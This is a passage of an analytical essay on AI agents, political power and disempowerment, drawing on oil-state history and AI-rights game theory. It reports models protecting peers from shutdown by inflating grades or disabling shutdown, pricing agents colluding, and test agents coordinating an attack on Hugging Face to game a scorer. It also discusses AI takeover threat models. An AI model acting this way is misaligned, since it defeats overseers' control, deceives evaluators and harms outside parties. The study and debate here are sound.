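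Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed 21,828 of these choices to see whether models also favoured their own writing. After allowing for how appealing each model's text was to the other models, he found that a model's own text had an advantage of 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The data would probably have revealed an advantage of 3.4 points or more. The order of the texts often mattered more than who wrote them. In the runs that recorded order, the typical model chose by position, regardless of content, on about 40 percent of items.

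The models in this study therefore prefer similar writing, but a shared preference for a style does not make them a political group. The preference could still harm some people. If an employer uses a model to sort applications, the model may reject someone who wrote her own letter in favour of someone who had a model write it. Both applicants are human, so the conflict would be between people who use AI and people who don't.

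Yujin Potter and colleagues tested something closer to loyalty in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). They gave eight models office tasks, such as grading another agent or clearing files from a server, in which following instructions would lead to the other agent's shutdown or deletion. Each model also saw a record of how well it had worked with the other agent. All eight sometimes protected the other agent, for example by giving it an inflated grade or disabling the shutdown, and the rate reached 99 percent in some cases. They protected cooperative peers more, but they also protected uncooperative ones. Dawn Song, who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention preserving a peer.

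A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, found the same general pattern in five of these models, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose his job if the model gave him a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI. The test had at most 100 runs per condition, so it could have missed a small difference, but it suggests that the models were protecting a colleague, human or AI.

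The replication also found that smaller models in the Qwen3.5 family generally protected peers more than larger models did. If protecting peers were a deliberate strategy, it should be more common in models that are better at planning. The models recognise their peers, but there is little sign so far that they treat AI agents as one side and humans as the other.

### Collective action

Pricing agents can cooperate without any loyalty to each other. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes research on *autonomous algorithmic collusion*, in which algorithms reach prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning algorithms could do this. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers and found that some also kept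 prices above the competitive level. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which language models running competing firms divided up markets without communicating.

Such cooperation depends on each agent's incentives. Suppose two agents each earn 5 per period while both keep prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 9 once, and both earn 2 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping prices high is worth 50 and undercutting is worth 27. If one owner sets its agent's discount factor to 0.5, keeping prices high is worth 10 to that agent and undercutting is worth 11, so it undercuts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) confirms that differences in patience make collusion harder to sustain, and notes that earlier studies usually tested nearly identical agents. While it lasts, collusion helps the agents' owners and harms their customers.

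Agents cooperated on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of them on cybersecurity problems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research non-profit METR, found that about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in.

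Some of the test problems were impossible by mistake. METR inferred that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could pass anyway. Stealing the answers seemed a less important motive. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the shared effort and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused, and a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes the passage where it did so.

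Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Olson would have expected each agent to leave that work to someone else. Andrew Hall, who studies political economy at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called this "rational sacrifice", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). But the sacrifice was often small, because agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One recruiter pointed out to an agent that it had no score to lose.

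The test the agents were all taking can explain their common aim. They had similar problems and, as far as they knew, the same scorer, so a trick that worked for one could help many others. Wijk and colleagues do not report that the agents sought anything for AI agents in general, such as protection from shutdown. Activity fell sharply after many of the runs ended on 12 July. In these respects, the agents' cooperation resembled group cheating on an exam more than political organizing.

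The agents' willingness to help "peers" is harder to explain by the test alone, since students who cheat together do not usually fail on purpose so that others can pass. Training may have given the agents a general habit of cooperation that would appear in other tasks too. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose, or the similar channels that OpenAI has said agents had used during training since May. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the evidence.

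AI agents can therefore act collectively, at least for a short time and on a shared task. Within days, they had coordinators, a division of labour and rules for avoiding conflicts. Marx's smallholders could not organise in this way, although they had a lasting common interest. Such organisation can be dangerous even without a political aim. According to Mother Jones, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

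### Alliances between agents and humans

Agents may side with their owners against other owners, as pricing agents already do in experiments. Wealth would then buy more de facto power, because a rich owner could run more agents, and any pressure to change the rules would come from owners. The agents' shared preferences could be a weakness in such a conflict. *Institutional AI* cites Affonso (2026), in which online platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit biases in what AI shopping agents choose, so the shopper loses even though an agent is acting for him.

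Some agents could also side with some humans against others. In the replication, a model inflated an employee's score to save his job, siding with him against the employer who had set the task. If agents did this often, employees might gain an ally inside the systems that managers use to supervise them. But the same tendency could protect a manager's friends from a fair review, since the models gave more help to colleagues who had a good record with them.

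A longer-lasting alliance could form around property. Arbel and colleagues propose companies that humans would own and AI agents would run. They expect the agents in charge to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since others might waste the company's money or computing power. Even agents with lasting goals and resources might then be divided among many competing companies instead of forming one class. The human owners would have a reason to defend their companies, much as English landowners who bought shares in overseas trade came to support the merchants' demands for limits on the king.

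## What happens to citizens when the state no longer needs their work

AI agents could weaken citizens without organising or wanting power, by doing work that governments and employers now need people to do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures have served people partly because they could not function without them. People also influence these systems deliberately, such as by voting or choosing what to buy, but the paper suggests that being needed may matter more, and that we overlook this because every society so far has needed people. AI could weaken almost everyone who works, unlike the plague, which strengthened English peasants.

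### Four ways in which states need people

Governments raise much of their money by taxing people's work, so they have a reason to educate people and help them earn more. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, its government could fund itself by taxing the profits. It would then lose little revenue by neglecting schools.

A ruler who orders soldiers or police to fire on a crowd needs them to obey. They may refuse, especially if they come from the same towns as the protesters, or they may stand aside while someone else overthrows the ruler. Automated weapons and surveillance would leave fewer people able to refuse.

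Officials and judges interpret the rules they apply, and some resist orders they think are wrong. Replacing them with an AI system that the government fully controls would remove those who take bribes, but also those who object on grounds of conscience. If AI also drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need AI to understand their own rights.

A strike does little harm when machines do the work, and surveillance could help the police stop a protest before it grows. In the worked example of Acemoglu and Robinson's franchise model, citizens could gain 80 by revolting, so an elite that rarely faced a threat had to give them the vote. If automated policing reduced that gain to 10 and the chance of a threat in any period were 0.2, the elite could prevent revolt by paying citizens about 3.6 whenever a threat arose, and would not need to extend the vote.

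The economy and culture could change in similar ways. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and most consumers have money because they work. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading those beliefs.

This could happen without an AI system seeking power or a person planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to one that does not, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. Redistribution would replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed their work.

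In late 2026, states and employers still need most people's work. About 22 percent of American firms use AI, up from 18 percent eight months earlier, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 percent below that of their peers. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labour's share of US GDP had stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. The argument is therefore about what would happen if AI replaced far more work than it has.

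### States that live on oil

The closest historical parallel is the *rentier state*, which gets much of its revenue from abroad, usually by selling oil, and needs few of its citizens to produce that revenue. The "resource curse" is the claim that such wealth harms a country, in this case by keeping it undemocratic.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this question on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and each country's democracy score five years earlier. An increase in fuel exports from nothing to 34 percent of GDP, roughly Saudi Arabia's level in 1995, was associated with a democracy score about 1.2 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 10, five years later.

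Ross found at least limited support for three explanations. Governments with oil revenue can keep taxes low and buy support, and they can spend more on security forces. Oil also makes a country richer without creating many of the skilled jobs that give workers bargaining power. AI might have all three effects.

However, countries with oil may differ from others in ways that Ross did not measure. When he allowed for lasting differences between countries, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo focused on this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data going back to 1800, they found no resource curse. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource wealth grew.

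Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that countries with oil should be compared with countries without it. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries did so much faster. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, they found that the two groups moved to democracy at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but that after 1980 countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

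Andersen and Ross's explanation is that foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. They cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. This fits the timing, but they acknowledge that they lack the data on nationalisation to prove it. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The same large rise in oil income lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984.

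If governments can ignore citizens more easily when their income doesn't depend on citizens' work, it matters who collects the profits from AI. A government that took most of the profits would resemble an oil state after the 1970s. If private companies kept them, the government would have less money of its own and would find it harder to ignore citizens, but citizens would face very rich companies instead.

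There is also evidence that countries become more democratic when their oil runs down. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) follows 36 countries from ten years before their peak in oil production per person to twenty years after it. Democracy scores had been flat relative to the group's general trend, then began to rise at the peak. After 15 years they were about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale. Government revenue fell and pro-democracy protests increased, as the theory predicts. The peaks came in different years in different countries, which makes a single outside cause less likely, though other events could still have coincided with them. The result suggests that citizens can regain influence when a government needs them again. However, AI's output may never decline the way an oil well's does.

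Oil does not always have this effect. Oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, according to research by Thad Dunning cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*. Dunning argues that a government with oil money can pay for public services without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to fear the voters. Income from AI could make democracy less threatening to the rich in the same way.

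Houle (2017), in *A two-step theory and test of the oil curse*, separates the fall of a dictatorship from what follows it. He finds that oil has mixed effects on whether a dictatorship falls, but that when one does fall, oil makes democracy less likely to replace it.

Even very rich oil states have needed some people. Oil freed Iran's Shah from relying on taxpayers, but he still needed oil workers and soldiers. In late 1978 striking oil workers cut off much of his revenue, and in February 1979 the army, on which he had spent heavily, declared itself neutral and his government fell. AI could replace people in those roles too, so the effects of oil may understate the danger to citizens.

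### Mass armies and political rights

Rulers who needed millions of soldiers had a reason to offer them something in return. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, tested a version of this idea with data on inheritance taxes in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000. After countries mobilised mass armies, their top tax rates rose much more than those of countries that did not. A similar comparison showed that extending the vote made little difference. They argue that when the poor risked their lives, people thought it fair for the rich to pay more.

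This evidence is about taxes, and the link between armies and the vote is less clear. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21, and to men of 19 and 20 who had served in the war. But the Netherlands and Sweden, which had stayed neutral, also adopted universal suffrage at about that time. After both world wars, Mississippi kept most returning Black veterans from voting despite their service.

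If rights depended on the need for soldiers, they should have weakened when armies shrank. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) covers thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. It finds that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century and that precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and many European countries later did the same. Their citizens kept the vote, which seems to have outlasted the need for mass armies better than high taxes on the rich did, since top tax rates fell in many of these countries. But these states still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers.

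### Groups that outlived their economic importance

British landowners kept political privileges long after cheap imported grain began to reduce their rents in the late 1870s. The House of Lords, where most members had inherited their seats, could veto laws until 1911. Removing the veto required the Lords' consent, and the Conservative Party had an interest in protecting a chamber it controlled. The Lords consented only after the king agreed to create enough new members to outvote them. Hereditary peers kept their automatic right to a seat until 1999.

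Before oil, Kuwait's ruler relied on duties paid by the country's merchants, so he had to listen to them. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made him less accountable to the merchants, who accepted a smaller political role in return for a share of the new wealth. Citizens who lived on payments from AI profits might be in a similar position. They could be comfortable for as long as the government chose to pay, but have little power to object if it stopped.

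Pensioners are a more hopeful example. Most no longer work and many depend on the state, yet since 2011 the British government has raised the state pension in almost every year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5 percent. Pensioners are numerous and likely to vote. Younger people also have parents who need pensions, and expect to need one themselves. These protections have limits. After 2010, the Greek government repeatedly cut pensions to meet the terms of its international loans.

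Pensioners can also count on the support of workers, whom the state does need. If AI did nearly all the work, citizens would have no such allies and would need the support of whoever owned or controlled the AI.

### What citizens start with

Unlike the subjects of most oil monarchies, citizens of democracies would enter this period with votes, property and courts. *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that greater dependence on resources made a dictatorship less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether a democracy survived. The paper argues that countries such as Norway and Canada already had institutions that let voters control how the government spent its oil money.

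This is probably the best evidence against the pessimistic view, and it shows that de jure power can hold when a government gains a new source of income. But Norway's fuel exports were only about 13 percent of its GDP in 1995, according to Ross's figures. The country still relied on its people for most of its output and all of its soldiers and judges. No democracy in these data had stopped needing most of its citizens.

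A critic of Kulveit and colleagues argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still own capital after they stopped earning wages. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they earned wages, competition from cheap copies might keep their wages low, and governments could tax those wages. The critic also doubts that national leaders and the heads of AI companies would let themselves lose control, since there are few of them and they could ask reliable AI systems for advice. They might lose control if the systems were misaligned (pursuing aims their users did not intend).

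The critic therefore thinks that a small group would probably end up with most of the power, and that this is a serious risk. This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power. But people who own almost nothing have little reason to feel reassured by it, because what happens to them depends on whether the law would make the owners share.

Wider ownership might help, and Alaska has tried it with oil. Its constitution puts part of the state's oil revenue into a fund whose principal the legislature cannot spend, and since 1982 residents have received a yearly dividend from the earnings. But the constitution does not protect the dividend, whose size was set by ordinary law. In 2016, when oil revenue had collapsed, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A scheme that gave people shares in AI companies would have the same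 weakness unless they held the shares as their own property, and even then a government could tax or seize them.

### The case for taxing AI early

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and produce. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that charged a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The company that supplied the computing power would check the number of tokens and report the tax due. Each country would tax the AI used within its borders, so a country with no AI companies of its own would also receive revenue.

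The proposed token tax would give jobs only limited protection. Irwin and colleagues support taxes that stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, but they would exempt AI that businesses use to produce other goods and services. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay no token tax on that use. The exemption avoids discouraging investment, but it leaves out much of the automation that threatens wages. People who ran models on their own computers would also be hard to tax.

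A tax on AI would give the government money to support people who had lost their jobs, but that income would not depend on their work, which is a deeper problem if Kulveit and colleagues are right about rentier states. Gulf governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in how they are governed. Irwin and colleagues are wrong to write that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, and their claim obscures this political problem.

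The critic of Kulveit and colleagues would rather wait, because gradual problems give people time to understand them and powerful AI could help solve them. Waiting is reasonable if citizens would still have enough influence to change the rules once the harm became obvious. But the harm is the loss of that influence, so a tax or an ownership scheme may be easiest to pass while governments still need people's work.

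## Whether rules written for weaker AI agents would last

Rules about AI that pass while governments still need people's work would have to survive a later shift in capability toward the AI agents they govern. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every large payment that an AI agent makes. Three things could happen to it as agents became more capable:

- *People keep the rule.* They check each payment and refuse some of them.
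- *The rule survives but loses its effect.* The people in charge get thousands of requests a day, cannot follow the agents' reasoning and approve everything.
- *Someone rewrites the rule.* For example, legislators let agents make payments on their own authority.

Reading the law would not show whether it still had any effect. The Fifteenth Amendment, for example, stayed in force in Mississippi while protecting almost nobody there.

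### Who backs today's rules

An AI agent is currently someone's property. Its owner may copy, change or delete it, and courts and police protect that right. Companies and governments also control the chips, data centres and electricity that agents need. In July 2026 the rules of OpenAI's test did not stop its agents from attacking Hugging Face, but their activity fell sharply after many of the runs ended.

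Owners have strong reason to defend their control over their agents, but less reason to defend rules that limit what they may do with them. One such rule is a 2025 California law that requires AI companies to test whether their most advanced systems could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. English employers undermined the wage limits after the Black Death because each gained by breaking them, and competing AI companies could undermine rules on AI for the same reason. Rules that restrict owners could therefore lose their effect before any agent is strong enough to resist its owner.

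### Why present law might lead to conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and whose goals partly conflict with ours. The owner of such a system would want to retrain it or replace it with a more obedient one. The system would have a reason to resist, since either would stop it from pursuing its goals. Governments would probably side with the owner, so the system might come to see people in general as a threat.

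They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so deleting an AI counts as an attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
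| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by keeping the peace. If humans keep the peace, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. Threatening to punish AIs would not help, because they already expect to be deleted.

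The numbers are only illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. If even the winner of a war would lose so much that each side preferred peace to victory, peace could last without any change in the law.

Promising AIs that nobody will shut them down is an obvious but fragile remedy. Their owners could still make them work almost entirely for human goals. In the paper's example, AIs then get 1,500 by obeying, compared with 1,000 by fighting, and humans get 3,500 when AIs obey. But if a successful attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give AIs the necessary 1,000 and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone.

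The promise is also hard to believe. Everything it gives AIs comes at the expense of humans, who could repeal it whenever they thought it was safe. If humans expected AIs to become stronger, they would have a reason to repeal it soon. The elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's franchise model has the same problem making a believable promise.

### How trade could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein propose giving these AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. A contract not to attack each other would be worthless, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it, but courts can enforce ordinary sales. In the model, each sale is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 sales both have gained more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking.

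This comparison makes peace look better than it should, because in the model a side that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. If the attacker could keep those earnings, only the loss of future trade would deter it.

The model also leaves out discounting, and the paper says including it would generally just increase the number of sales needed. But with a discount factor of 0.9 from one sale to the next, even an endless series of sales is worth only 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If 0.9 is instead the yearly discount factor, the two sides need about 176 sales a year. A year's trade then has to be worth more than about a tenth of what a successful attack would bring.

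Trade on that scale requires people to have something to sell, and they might, even if AIs were better at every task. Suppose an AI wants to use all its chips to find prime numbers. It would gain by paying people to maintain its servers, because people don't need advanced chips to live. But if the AI were short of electricity, which people also need, it would have a reason to seize the power supply and let them starve. Even if hiring people is worthwhile, their work may be worth less than a tenth of what an AI could take from them each year.

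Research on human conflicts gives the proposal some support. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. But all this evidence is about people, and the gap in ability between people and advanced AI might be much larger than the gaps among people.

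### Whether law would make a difference

Realist scholars of international relations argue that states follow international law only when it suits them. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours in close-knit communities settle most disputes without using the law. If law matters as little between AIs and humans, they would trade when it benefited them and otherwise fight, whatever rights the law gave them.

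Salib and Goldstein reply that companies, judges and police usually follow the law. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract if the law treats the AI as property, even if doing so would make everyone safer. Law can also help when either peace or war could last. In their model, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. If trade is worth 10,000 to each side, an AI will trade when it thinks humans are more than one-sixth likely to trade too. If trade is worth 6,000, that likelihood must be above one half. Legal rights could raise the AI's estimate by showing what humans intend, much as a public rule helps citizens resist together in Weingast's account.

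This is a good argument that law would affect how people treat AIs. It gives less reassurance about how AIs would treat people once they were stronger. The paper accepts that the rights would fail if AIs no longer gained from trade or feared the costs of a war, and divides AI systems into three groups:

| Power of the AI | What it could do | Effect of contract and property rights |
|---|---|---|
| Low | People can reliably control it | Little, because it is not a serious threat |
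| Moderate | It might defeat people, but at a high cost and with a risk of losing | Trade can be worth more than war |
| High | It could win cheaply and safely, and has nothing to gain from trade | None, because it has no reason to keep the peace |

Salib and Goldstein think the moderate range of power is very wide. They accept that an AI with property could buy the means to become more powerful, but argue that without rights it would probably attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the war. This argument depends on humans and AIs without rights being in a prisoner's dilemma. If a moderately powerful AI might have stayed peaceful without rights, giving it wealth could make matters worse.

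To limit this danger, they would not give AIs the right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities. The law would forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence, and might require them to record how they used computing power. Fines could deter AIs that owned property. But these rules, too, are written for weaker agents, and would work only while people could detect violations and collect the fines.

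The paper also proposes granting the rights early, while people could still profit by exploiting weak AIs, because giving up that profit would show that people were serious about cooperating. But doing so would not bind AIs that later became stronger. It adds that early rights carry little risk, since people would unite to withdraw them after a serious attack. If people could withdraw the rights that easily, AIs would have less reason to rely on them.

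### Peace on new terms

A shift in power does not have to cause a war, because the weaker side can accept worse terms. Salib and Goldstein imagine that humans and AIs have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources. War is then worth, on average, 40 percent of the original resources to each side.

| AIs' chance of winning | What war is worth to AIs | What war is worth to humans | Human share that keeps the peace |
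|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 70% | 56% | 24% | 24% to 44% |
| 90% | 72% | 8% | 8% to 28% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% to 20.8% |

Suppose a law guarantees people half of all resources. If AIs' chance of winning a war rises from 50 to 90 percent, war becomes worth 72 percent of the resources to them, so they will prefer it to the half they get under the law. People could still keep the peace by accepting 28 percent or less, so the terms might change greatly without a war.

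No fixed share could survive that whole shift, because the ranges for 50 and 90 percent do not overlap. When war destroys 20 percent of resources, a fixed share can survive a shift of at most 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. If war destroyed half of the resources, an equal division could survive any shift, but if it destroyed only 1 percent, a fixed share could survive a shift of about one percentage point.

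Rules should therefore last longer if war would still do serious harm to the stronger side. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that people could trigger in an emergency to cripple the production of advanced chips. This might hurt AIs much more than people, who can do most ordinary computing on older kinds of chip. As people came to depend more on AI, however, they would lose more by triggering the system.

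### Why the shift itself could cause war

The table treats each level of power as permanent. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that expected changes in power could make a deal impossible, as they do in Powell's models. Suppose people and AIs divide output every year, with a discount factor of 0.9, and a war would permanently destroy 20 percent of that output. AIs have a 50 percent chance of winning now, which will rise to 90 percent next year and stay there.

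Going to war now is worth four years' output to people. Peace is worth at most about 3.5 years' output to them, because the best they could get is all of this year's output and 28 percent of each later year's. They would do better to attack while they were still strong enough, perhaps by shutting the AIs down. People might therefore be the first to break a law that protected AIs.

Goldstein expects AIs to gain power because more data and computing power make models better in fairly predictable ways, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may increasingly help to build better AIs. He thinks sudden changes are especially dangerous because they leave less time to negotiate. Some compromises would also shift power themselves. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, while gaining even a limited right to improve itself would strengthen it.

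The two sides may also disagree about who would win a war. If people think they have a 50 percent chance and AIs think their own chance is 90 percent, people will want at least 40 percent of the resources and AIs at least 72 percent. These demands add up to 112 percent, so no division can satisfy both. Such disagreements are likely because test scores are a poor guide to an AI's chance of winning a war, and no such war has ever happened.

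A war between people and AIs may also be hard to limit. Armies sometimes spare enemy civilians because the enemy could otherwise attack theirs. AIs may have no civilians or cities, so people could not threaten to retaliate in kind.

Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, measuring them better, and bringing AIs into democratic institutions, perhaps as citizens. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights for AIs, and point out that foreign companies have secure contracts in countries where they cannot vote. But governments respect those contracts partly because they gain from the trade. Under the franchise model, AIs might not trust their property rights without some control over future laws. Giving votes to agents that could copy themselves would create a larger problem, because the agents could soon outvote people and write the laws.

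### A legal order that excludes people

AIs might keep human law because they would lose more by replacing it than by obeying it. People own the factories, power plants and most of the wealth. If taxes and regulations were not too heavy, a company run by AIs could grow faster by renting a factory than by founding a new society in the desert. AIs might also pay taxes to support people, as workers do to support pensioners, because they would lose more by refusing. But unlike workers, they would not expect to need a pension themselves.

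*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours, just as a farmer can take eggs from his hens without getting a reputation as a thief. AIs might also be able to check each other's honesty by inspecting each other's minds, or build a new AI they all trusted. People could not safely join an agreement that relied on the new AI, because they could not tell whether it would cheat them. A single AI might also become dominant, and it would then not need laws to deal with others.

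Yudkowsky and Soares compare human control of advanced AI to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They predict that the human residents would soon hold nearly all the real power, although nobody could say exactly how.

White residents of Mississippi likewise kept the benefits of law for themselves while preventing most Black residents from voting. The federal government eventually intervened, but people might have no stronger ally against advanced AI.

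The comparison with mice, however, assumes a very large gap in ability. Mice cannot threaten to destroy a city's power supply or offer its residents useful work. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would not protect people from an AI that could win a war at little loss to itself and had no use for trade. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about how capable an AI would have to be to reach that point. To exclude people together, AIs would also have to act as one group, and today's agents mostly serve rival owners.

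### Where the comparison with history breaks down

Theories of institutional change assume that groups use power for their own benefit. AI agents might not, if their developers trained them to follow rules. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors argue that developers should train AI agents to want to comply with the law, as Salib and Goldstein note. Such an agent would obey even a rule it could safely break, like the officials in Hart's account who accept the law as a standard for their own conduct.

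Law-following AI agents would make rules less likely to lose their effect through disobedience, but they could not stop people from rewriting those rules. If a small group gained control of the legislature, agents that obeyed every law would enforce the group's new laws, even where human officials might have refused.

It is also unclear how well such training would work. Agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised it was unethical.

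AI agents could weaken rules that apply to each agent separately by copying themselves. Suppose a law lets each agent spend $1,000 a year on political campaigns. An agent that made a thousand copies of itself could spend $1 million through them without breaking the law.

The speed of change also matters. English serfdom declined over about 150 years, which gave lords and peasants time to try new arrangements. A legislature may need years to pass a law, and AI capabilities could change greatly in that time. Rules with a scheduled review might adapt better, but only if people still had enough power by then to insist on the terms they wanted.

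Growing dependence on AI could also weaken a rule, even if no agent became better at fighting. Suppose a group of agents breaks a rule, which costs the country 5 percent of its output, while shutting them down would cost 2 percent. The government has a good reason to enforce the rule. But if hospitals, banks and power companies came to rely on the agents, so that a shutdown would cost 20 percent, the government would probably tolerate the violation. It could avoid this by keeping people or other systems ready to take over the work, but backups would be expensive, and companies without them could charge lower prices.
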